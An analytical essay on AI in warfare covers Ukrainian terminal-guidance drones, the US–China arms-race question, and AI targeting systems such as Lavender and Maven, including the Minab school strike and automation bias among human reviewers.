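Terminal guidance cuts the cost of a hit by three-quarters for an ordinary pilot but by only about a third for an expert. Its value comes mostly from replacing skill, which is scarce in a long war. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. The hit rates may be unreliable because they come from interviews rather than a controlled trial, and some interviewees sell the modules.

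Ukraine began buying AI-enhanced drones in 2024 with an order of 10,000, or about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Bondar estimated that the armed forces wanted to raise that share to at least half in 2025, or about a million drones according to Breaking Defense (2025). The article predicted "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which seems much too high. If half of the drones became four times as likely to hit and the total stayed the same, there would be about 2.5 times as many hits.

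The million was a goal, but one Ukrainian manufacturer, NORDA Dynamics, has reportedly delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025. In spring 2026, Ukraine began to use AI targeting on fixed-wing drones that hunt supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Axe thinks this second development may prove decisive because Russia can't easily protect every truck on every road.

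The best-known figure about Ukrainian military AI counts detections, not strikes. In September 2024, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* that its Avengers platform was detecting 12,000 Russian vehicles and other pieces of equipment a week in video from drones and fixed cameras. These can't all be different vehicles, since 12,000 a week comes to over 600,000 a year, far more than Russia has in Ukraine. Avengers is a decision-support system, and people still did most of the classifying and logging when CSIS described it.

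Avengers began in 2022 as a volunteer project that trained models on footage from roadside cameras. When the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, their vehicles no longer passed the cameras, and the models became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which vehicles appear smaller and from other angles. It found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, did better than a single large one. By August 2026 the ministry was using its Avengers Labs platform to train a system that processes over 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of targets in real time, according to Janes, a defence publisher. Judging that detection rate also requires knowing how often the system flags a target where there is none.

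### Who chooses the target in late 2026

Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot chooses the target. Bondar told Nover in 2025 that "killer robots" had not yet reached the Ukrainian battlefield (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). In autumn 2026, The Fourth Law's test team told NPR that humans select the targets, and УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication") concluded that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator.

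But the missing step is small. The Ukrainian company ZIR System already sells a module, about the size of a bar of soap, that detects and locks onto targets automatically from a kilometre away. It recognises infantry and civilian cars as well as tanks, and a soldier could use that ability to avoid civilian cars or to attack them. The Fourth Law plans to combine terminal guidance, automatic target recognition and bomb release, so that a pilot only has to launch the drone and mark a point on the map. The drone would then fly there, attack and return in complete radio silence. Because nobody could approve a target during the flight, this would be an autonomous weapon by any of the common definitions, unless the pilot had picked out the exact target before launch.

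Russia may already have taken that step. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U can search for and choose targets with onboard AI. As with the Kargu-2, investigators can learn from wreckage what a drone was able to do, but seldom whether it chose its own target on its last flight. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027, according to NPR.

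Swarms are further behind. A true swarm is a group of drones that communicate, divide up the work and adapt to losses without a person directing each one. Early in 2025 CSIS found only small experiments. That September the Wall Street Journal reported that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer over a hundred times in combat, usually with three drones, far fewer than Russell's million drones in a shipping container. Jamming is part of the reason, because an enemy can attack the radio links that drones use to coordinate. It favours drones that can each work alone, and many such drones launched together could do a great deal of damage without being a swarm.

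### How the technology spreads

Russia had drones with onboard target tracking early in the war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that its Lancet loitering munition uses a small American-designed computer to follow targets by itself. They count at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries. Until about 2015, Harpy was the main one in service. For at least 14 models, besides the few they discuss by name, the published specifications suggest that the weapon can follow or attack individual people. Manufacturers tend to be vague about autonomy, so the specifications may overstate or understate what the weapons do in practice.

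The war has also made Russia's suppliers more like partners. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons, manufacturing help and components. North Korea can thus learn what works against jamming without fighting Ukraine for years. China has banned the sale of important drone and electronic components to Ukraine, which is one reason Ukraine wants to make its own. Ukraine produced 96.2% of the drones its forces used in 2024, though many contained foreign parts. Ukrainian companies encrypt their guidance software because an enemy can copy a drone's hardware in weeks.

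The clearest figures on drone attacks by armed groups come from Mexico. Kempkey and colleagues report that cartel drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023. People piloted these drones, and so far the cartels have gained human skill rather than AI. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, but the attacks had multiplied before those reports appeared.

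The cartel figures show how quickly an armed group can adopt cheap drones once a few members know how to fly them, but they don't confirm the 2015 letter's forecast that autonomous weapons would reach criminals and terrorists. A cartel that could buy a $100 module would have less need to send anyone abroad for training. Encryption may delay this, but Ukrainian developers built much of their software from open-source components that anyone can download.

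### Arms race or wartime adaptation

Journalists often describe this as a race. NPR calls it a "high-tech arms race", and McAuliffe (2026) uses the word in the title *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*. Each side is certainly responding to the other. Russia jams, Ukraine adds terminal guidance, Russia puts out decoys, and Ukraine retrains its models.

In an arms race in the strict sense, each side's build-up speeds up the other's. Ukraine added terminal guidance because Russia had jammers, and would have wanted it even if Russia had no AI drones. Ukraine also wants machines to replace soldiers in combat because it has fewer soldiers than Russia. Two countries at war will build as many drones as they can afford, with or without an arms race. The contest over autonomy inside Ukraine is therefore mostly wartime adaptation. Interceptors come closer to a race, because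 Ukraine builds faster ones in response to faster Russian drones. There is a stronger case that an arms race is under way among countries at peace that buy autonomous weapons because they have watched this war and fear that their rivals will learn from it first.

Restraint in the repeated game depends on how much each side values future years, and a government that may not survive this year can't give them much weight. It also has no way to inspect the invader's software. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents the problem as balancing survival, autonomy and ethics, and a rule that requires a country to lose will get little consideration.

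If terminal guidance were banned, Ukraine would need several times as many drones for each hit, while Russia might ignore the ban. A more realistic rule would allow terminal guidance but restrict what a drone may choose by itself. In 2021 the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. It suggested that others be used only against objects that are military by nature, for limited periods and in places without civilians. It believed at the time that these limits matched what armies were already doing.

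The ban on targeting people would restrict Ukraine fairly little today. Pilots could still attack soldiers and let the drone complete the attack. They would lose only the attacks where jamming keeps them from seeing whom they are about to kill. The limit to objects that are military by nature would restrict Ukraine more, because its campaign against Russian supply lines depends on hitting trucks and vans. The rule makes no difference as long as a pilot can pick out each truck, but if Russia managed to jam whole roads, Ukraine would have to choose between sparing the trucks and letting drones select which ones to hit. Civilians drive on those roads too, and the laws of war protect them from the defender as much as from the invader.

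A rule could also require armies to keep the video from the moment of lock-on. The pilot's link usually still works at that point, so the recording would show what was in the targeting box and that a person had selected it. Keeping the video would cost almost nothing, and such a recording from Libya might have settled the argument about the Kargu-2.

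## The US and Chinese programmes: is there a race?

The United States and China are at peace with each other, so wartime adaptation can't explain why both are developing autonomous weapons. They may be reacting to each other, or each may simply be modernising as the technology improves. Most of the public evidence is about the American programme.

### Replicator and its successors

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. The drones had to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. A panel at Brookings (2025), a Washington think tank, said they could operate in the air, on land or at sea, alone or in swarms. The plan was meant to offset China's larger numbers in a possible Indo-Pacific war, according to the radio station WTMA (2025).

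By the deadline the Pentagon had delivered only hundreds. It keeps the exact number secret, according to The Washington Times (2025). Aviation Today (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, who had directed the programme's first phase, still called it "sort of, mission accomplished" because thousands more were on contract.

A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by Responsible Statecraft, found that some of the systems the Pentagon picked were unreliable or too slow and expensive to manufacture in quantity, and that others "existed only as a concept". The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command many different drones in one attack. This is the most serious problem, because without such software a thousand drones need about a thousand operators.

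The drones were also less autonomous than the announcement implied. One of them was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition. Just Security notes that in earlier versions a human pilot mostly flew it and gave up control only for the final dive, which limited its autonomy to terminal guidance.

In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command. The following summer Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In a speech in September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each military service will set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

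The Autonomous Warfare Command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", according to a memo that Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The planning team is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army in heavy armour, though Vincent notes that France later won the war.

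For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG, up from $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Some of this increase, to about 240 times the earlier sum, comes from an accounting change. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request puts all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, under one heading for the first time. Much of the money would go to remotely piloted drones. Even so, Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026) ranks the sum among the world's ten largest defence budgets, ahead of Ukraine's.

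### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, published in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to the Department of Defense, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, including supervised guns that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The design of an autonomous weapon must also leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate it. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve every attack, although many people think it does.

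Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that officials can still waive some reviews and that key terms remain ambiguous. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision might sound like more regulation but in effect gave project managers "a green light". Both criticisms are fair, although a clear procedure at least makes someone responsible for each approval. Just Security infers from the directive that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon has not directly confirmed this.

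In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), says that competitors use autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI.

Days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. If Congress passed it, a president could no longer remove the review with a memorandum. Weapons would need fail-safes, a way for operators to stop them, and records of how they selected targets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

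### China's "intelligentized" warfare

China's leaders want what they call "intelligentized" warfare. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, the term usually translated as "intelligence" here means a significant degree of autonomy. China intends to introduce it over the coming decades, with a stated target of 2028–2030 for starting large-scale automation. One focus is the Wing Loong family of drones, which engineers are upgrading to depend less on remote operators.

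China also relies on "military-civil fusion", a policy of putting civilian companies and universities to work for the armed forces. Major Chinese universities already take part in AI weapons programmes.

In a later survey, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list three Chinese systems, each with a rough American counterpart. The table gives their status according to public information from 2019 to 2024.

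| Purpose | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that can release smaller drones | XQ-58A Valkyrie (in development) | Jetank (demonstrated) |
| Uncrewed surface ships | Ghost Fleet (deployed) | JARI-USV-A (demonstrated) |
| AI software for command staff | Defense Llama (demonstrated) | ChatBIT (demonstrated) |

The survey names twelve American systems, four of them deployed, and three Chinese ones, which had only reached the demonstration stage. This doesn't show that the United States is far ahead, because China's programmes face much less public scrutiny. American companies advertise their weapons, Congress debates the budgets, and journalists find out when a programme like Replicator falls short. A demonstration of Jetank also can't show whether its drones would choose their own targets.

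### Why either side would want them

The American case for building autonomous weapons centres on Taiwan. To invade the island, China would have to send an army across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, in ships that are easy to find and slow to replace. China could use most of its forces from nearby, while American reinforcements would have to cross an ocean. Thousands of drones already in the region could attack the fleet in the first hours. If China's leaders expected to lose the fleet, they might decide not to invade.

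The drones would need some autonomy because China would jam their radio links, as Russia does in Ukraine. Warships raise fewer legal problems as targets than trucks do, but an invasion fleet could also include civilian ferries.

Drones are also a cheap way to fight a larger force. If each drone costs $100,000 and the defender shoots it down with a $1 million missile, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker and may run out of missiles first. But China can make the same calculation, and it manufactures many of the components that other countries' drones depend on. A contest to field large numbers of cheap drones may therefore suit China better than the United States.

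A state may also fear being the only side to hold back, which is the worst result it can get in the payoff table. Robert Work, while deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors adopted "Terminators" that made decisions faster than people, even if those decisions were bad.

These arguments are serious, and a rival's reaction doesn't necessarily refute them. The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued that arming can be a state's best choice even when its competitor will arm in response. This depends largely on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence. Drones that can only sink an invasion fleet make Taiwan safer without threatening China's cities. But drones with the range to reach the strait from a distance could also enforce a blockade or strike Chinese ports, so Chinese planners have to prepare for those possibilities.

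### Does the competition meet the definition?

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original directive, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there is no AI arms race. AI, he points out, is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than like a missile. He also applies a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, under which an arms race requires all of the following:

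- Two or more states increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time. Wallace considered 4–5% a year normal after inflation, and above 10% a sign of a race.
- Military competition drives the increase, and domestic causes do not.
- The states have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.

Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the last condition, but thought that military AI clearly did not meet the one on spending. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition". Replicator's problems with unfinished drones and missing software support that description, since they were failures of adoption.

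The spending argument is weaker, because Wallace's test concerns how fast spending grows and the 0.7% share only measures how large AI spending is. Autonomy can also be too cheap to show up in a budget. A million guidance modules at the Ukrainian price of $100 would cost $100 million, less than 0.01% of the latest American budget request.

That request would raise the whole US defence budget by 42% to $1.5 trillion, far above Wallace's threshold. But $350 billion of it depends on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Without that money, the budget would grow by about 9% before inflation, just below the threshold. China's official defence budget has grown by roughly 7% a year in recent years, although many foreign analysts think it leaves out a good deal of spending. Total spending therefore does not show both countries racing at once,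 and neither government publishes a figure for autonomous weapons alone.

The reasons American officials give are clearer evidence of a race. Hicks presented Replicator as an answer to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that in 2021 a US commission on AI warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and called for a five-fold rise in Pentagon AI spending. Hegseth has said that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins", according to Lawfare.

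Claims of a race call for some caution, because citing a rival is a good way to get money. Transformer describes the 2021 commission as full of industry insiders, whose companies stood to gain from its advice. Hegseth also justified the Autonomous Warfare Command mainly by the lessons of Ukraine. This supports the argument of Kempkey and colleagues that smaller wars speed up competition among the great powers, but those lessons would be a reason to modernise even without competition from China.

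In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" through new technology. The accusation shows that the government was concerned about American weapons in general, but not that any particular Chinese drone programme grew because of an American one.

Similar weapons systems are the least reliable sign of a race. Both navies may want uncrewed ships because crews are expensive, in which case the Ghost Fleet and the JARI-USV-A are similar but neither is a response to the other. A response can also look different from what provoked it, as with Replicator, which was supposed to counter Chinese ships and missiles with drones.

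The evidence shows that the United States is reacting to China. China is probably reacting to the United States too, but there is little public evidence of this for autonomous weapons.

### Racing against an uncertain rival

Scharre doesn't find the absence of a formal arms race very reassuring. He thinks the two countries are in a security dilemma, and that merely believing in a race can lead armed forces to cut corners on testing. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. No foreign rival was involved, so schedule pressure alone can be dangerous.

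The same pressure exists now. According to Lawfare, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

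Simmons-Edler and colleagues disagree with Scharre about the race itself. They argue that uncertainty about what AI weapons can do has already fuelled arms-race dynamics and led several countries to invest heavily. To see how this could happen, suppose a government believes that a rival's breakthrough would cost it $500 billion if it were unprepared, and that preparing costs $50 billion. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a breakthrough is above 10%. If the rival is secretive, the government will struggle to be confident that the chance is lower, even if the rival has nothing. The rival then sees the $50 billion being spent and raises its own estimate of the government's chance of a breakthrough.

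Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was in fact ahead, but the fear helped speed up its missile programme. Scharre's definition requires two budgets that rise together, so it can exclude a build-up against an imagined lead. If uncertainty drives the competition, information about the other side's weapons could slow it even without a limit on their number.

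### Telling a race from parallel modernisation

In Richardson's equations, parallel modernisation would mean that each state builds arms for its own reasons and reacts little or not at all to the other's. Several observations could help distinguish this from an arms race.

China adopted its policy of intelligentized warfare years before Hicks announced Replicator, so the policy can't be a response to Replicator, though it may be a response to earlier American programmes. Analysts could also look at what each country buys. If the Pentagon mostly wanted to copy Ukraine's success, it would buy large numbers of short-range quadcopters. Buying long-range anti-ship drones would suggest it was preparing for China in particular.

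Many of the other countries that make loitering munitions have no rival on the scale of China or the United States. If these countries automate about as quickly as the two powers, falling prices and better software probably explain most of the trend. Rivalry is the more likely explanation if the United States and China pull far ahead, even after allowing for their larger budgets.

A country's reaction to bad news about a rival's programme would be even more informative. A country that is racing should slow down somewhat when it learns that its rival's swarms don't work, whereas one that is only modernising has no reason to change its plans. Replicator's public failure in 2025 could have tested this, but outsiders know too little about Chinese spending to say whether China slowed down. The next test may come in October 2027, when the Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start work, shortly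 before China's 2028–2030 target. If China then brings its schedule forward and cites the new command as the reason, that would be much better evidence of a two-sided race than any now available.

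## Gaza and Iran: choosing targets at machine speed

Wartime use of software that proposes what to attack already provides some evidence about Hegseth's belief that "speed wins". Israel used such decision-support systems in Gaza from October 2023, and the United States used one to plan its strikes on Iran in 2026. Both governments maintain that a person decided on every strike, which would mean that none of these systems was an autonomous weapon, but how much those people actually decided is disputed.

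### From surveillance to a strike

A targeting system turns a large amount of surveillance into a list of things to bomb. The details vary, but it works roughly like this:

1. The army collects data, such as drone video, satellite images, radar signals and phone records.
2. Software searches the data for possible targets. It may label a vehicle in a video, or score how likely a person is to belong to an armed group.
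3. Targets that score above a threshold go on a list, which the software may rank by importance.
4. A person reviews each target, weighs the likely civilian harm and approves or rejects the attack.
5. The software suggests an aircraft or missile, and an officer orders the strike.
6. Analysts assess the damage, and their reports help to produce the next list.

The American version is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that Google left after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir now builds it. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the US command for the Middle East was feeding 179 data sources into it by 2024. Possible targets appear on the screen in a yellow box. The user can select one, compare weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack without leaving the program. Previously, staff had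 to move this information between eight or nine systems.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps used Maven to match the pace of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor". That may be true, but the exercise results it cites measure speed and staffing, and it gives no figures for mistakes.

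### Lavender

The most detailed account of such a system in use is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza, a population of 2.3 million, a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to find people who resembled them.

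A book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit lists clues that a system of this kind could use, including frequent changes of phone or address. Many civilians lose their phones and flee their homes during a bombing campaign, so such changes are weaker evidence than they might be in peacetime. One source also said that the training data included civil defence workers, which would teach a model to treat their communication patterns as those of militants.

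At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without checking the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to hear whether the voice on the phone was a man's. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in just over five 40-hour weeks.

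This check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother. The officer said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, where the air force usually bombed him. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

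The Israeli military (IDF) denies much of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts must verify every target independently and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

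Some of these statements could be consistent if officers ignored the written rules, but the denial about AI is harder to believe. In a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, the head of the intelligence unit's AI centre described a system that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli targeting tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But outsiders can't fully check the claims unless the military opens its systems to them, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out.

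### What a 10% error rate means

If 10% of the 37,000 people were not militants, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700. The 10% figure is only a rough estimate because it comes from a sample of several hundred. If the staff checked 400 names, the true rate was probably between 7% and 13%, or 2,600 to 4,800 people. These figures are not death tolls, because the air force did not attack everyone on the list.

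The real number could be higher, because the army moved the threshold. On days when there were too few targets, an officer said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". A lower threshold adds names that are less certain than those already on the list. Suppose the staff drew their sample from a list of 20,000 names, 10% of them wrong, and the army later added 17,000 more, 25% wrong. The full list would contain 6,250 mistakes, or 17%, but the quoted figure would still be the 10% from the original check.

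The error rate also leaves out everyone near the target. Imagine 100 strikes on homes, each of which kills five civilians besides the man Lavender marked. If ten of the marked men were civilians too, 510 civilians die. A perfect version of Lavender would have prevented ten strikes and saved 60 of them. The other 450 would still have died, because they lived with men Lavender had identified correctly. On these assumptions, the human decision to bomb family homes did far more harm than the software's mistakes.

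### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Using Maven, the American military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before.

A rate of one target every 86 seconds doesn't show how long each review took, because planners can review targets weeks before a war and many people can work at once. Even if they had reviewed every target on the day itself and spent an hour on each, they would have needed only about 42 reviews in progress at any time.

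The staff time available for each target is a more useful number. Working around the clock, 20 people could spend 29 minutes of staff time on each of 1,000 targets in a day, while 2,000 people could spend 48 hours on each. The same interval between strikes could therefore allow careful review or almost none. Neither CSIS nor Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives the number of people who reviewed the Iranian targets.

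The pace slowed after the first day. By the White House's count, the military hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites an Axios report that in July the American commander in the region said the target list "had been mostly exhausted". Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Israeli officers said their superiors shouted at them for more targets once they had used up the existing ones. Faster software doesn't increase the number of military targets an enemy has, so an army that measures success in strikes will be tempted to accept weaker targets.

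### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and Klare puts it at more than 170. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) calls the strike the worst case of civilian harm from American operations in decades.

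The school had once been part of a military base. A preliminary American assessment, which Klare summarises, found that intelligence maps did not show that it had been converted to civilian use. However, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, public information showed a school on the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. A reviewer who did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the maps.

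Later press reports, citing American officials, blame ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as well as the outdated intelligence. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But officials told the New York Times in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

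These explanations are compatible. The record was out of date, the software may have passed it on, and someone approved the target without noticing the mistake. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision, but a person can do that and still rely too much on the software. This kind of mistake is not new. Crootof (2026), a legal scholar who holds the Pentagon responsible rather than AI, recalls the 2015 American strike on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people.

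Speed may still have contributed. If the military could have hit only 100 targets that day, planners would presumably have started with the most important ones, which analysts tend to know best, and might have left out a building on an old base.

The Pentagon's inquiry has been slow. In July, three sources told CNN that it had been with a military command for months while leaders delayed ordering a standard intelligence review (CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026)). That month, Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that members of Congress wanted the findings published. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), published in September, investigators had found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed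 to the strike. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings. A UN mission, which counted 157 deaths, saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was part of Maven at the time, although the Pentagon was cutting ties with the company in a dispute over military uses. Claude lets analysts query Maven in plain language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. According to Klare, the combined system can also draw up target lists, rank them by strategic importance and revise them within minutes of a damage report. The News (2026), reprinting the Washington Post, reported that Maven helped prioritize targets in Iran. These reports describe what Claude can do inside Maven but give little detail about what it did with any particular target, and they don't establish whether it played any part in the choice of the school.

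### How approval becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it enough. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, warned during the Iran war that it could reduce the approval of targets to "a mere formality". The Israeli officers' testimony is better evidence than an expert's prediction because it describes how this happened. At first they checked whether Lavender had made a mistake. Because it was usually right, they stopped checking anything except the target's sex, and one officer said he had "zero added value as a human".

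Even a diligent reviewer may stop objecting to the software's choices. Suppose the software is right about 90 of every 100 names, and an officer's quick judgement is right 80% of the time, independently of the software. The officer will object to 8 of the 10 civilians on the list, but also to 18 of the 90 militants, so 18 of the 26 objections will be mistaken. An officer who gets feedback will learn that disagreeing with the software is usually an error, and may reasonably stop doing it. Yet a careful second look at those 26 names would have saved eight of the ten civilians. The officer's quick judgement is too unreliable to settle the matter, but it is a good reason to investigate further.

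The example assumes that the officer and the software make different mistakes. In Minab they may have relied on the same outdated record. A reviewer who checks a target only against the database it came from will not catch errors in that database. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to consult another source.

Better software could make the bias worse. Pentagon data published in 2024, which Air Force Times cites, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The figures are old, and the system has improved since. Someone who sees four mistakes in every ten labels will keep looking for them, but would probably stop if only one label in a thousand were wrong.

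### Whether the principle covers these systems

As worded, the Asilomar principle does not cover Lavender or Maven, because both require a person to act before an attack. The ICRC's definition also excludes them, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues list both among the systems that meet their two criteria.

Lavender, as the officers describe it, was close to being an autonomous weapon. Software chose the man and signalled when he was at home, and the officer spent 20 seconds on a check that could not detect the usual mistake. If removing a reviewer would hardly change which people are attacked, the weapon is autonomous in every respect that matters to those people. Armies could test this by slipping known false targets into the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. The proportion of the software's actual recommendations that they reject is less informative, since a low figure could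 mean either careless reviewers or an accurate list.

The reasons behind the principle apply more clearly here than its wording does. The American commander in the Iran war praised AI for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". If faster decisions give an advantage, a rival has a reason to speed up its own, and cutting human review is an obvious way to save time. Russell feared that weapons could kill on a large scale if nobody had to supervise each one, and software that lets 20 people do the work of 2,000 brings that somewhat closer.

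But each strike still uses a bomb or missile. One of the Israeli officers said the army stopped the mass bombing of junior militants after a week or two, mainly to save munitions. Cheap autonomous drones would weaken that limit too, so automated target selection and autonomous drones are more dangerous together than either is alone.

### When the software could spare civilians

Decision-support software could also make war less deadly for civilians. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such systems his staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Software that gathers the data gives staff more time to check whether a building is a barracks. It can also show where civilians are on the same screen as the target. The Israeli officer who described the 20-second checks still trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier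 who lost a friend two days ago". Arkin makes a similar argument for robots.

Russell's reply to Arkin applies here too, because the benefit depends on how many more attacks an army makes. If it strikes ten times as many targets, total harm falls only if the harm per strike falls by more than 90%. The calculation is more favourable if the army would have hit the same targets anyway over a longer period, or if the speed ends the war sooner. The speed did not shorten the war in Iran, where fighting was still going on nine months later.

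Early evidence gives little support to the hope that AI targeting will reduce civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose, but this doesn't show that Maven was the cause, because the number of strikes it assisted is classified.

Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, the men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, and people wrongly concluded that it was a threat. Better detection can increase civilian harm if it gives soldiers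 more possible targets without identifying what they are.

Software can also help identify reasons not to attack. The Decoder mentions that automated checks against public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious targets for a person to examine. After Minab, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. It still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a person has to correct them to prevent the same mistake from recurring.

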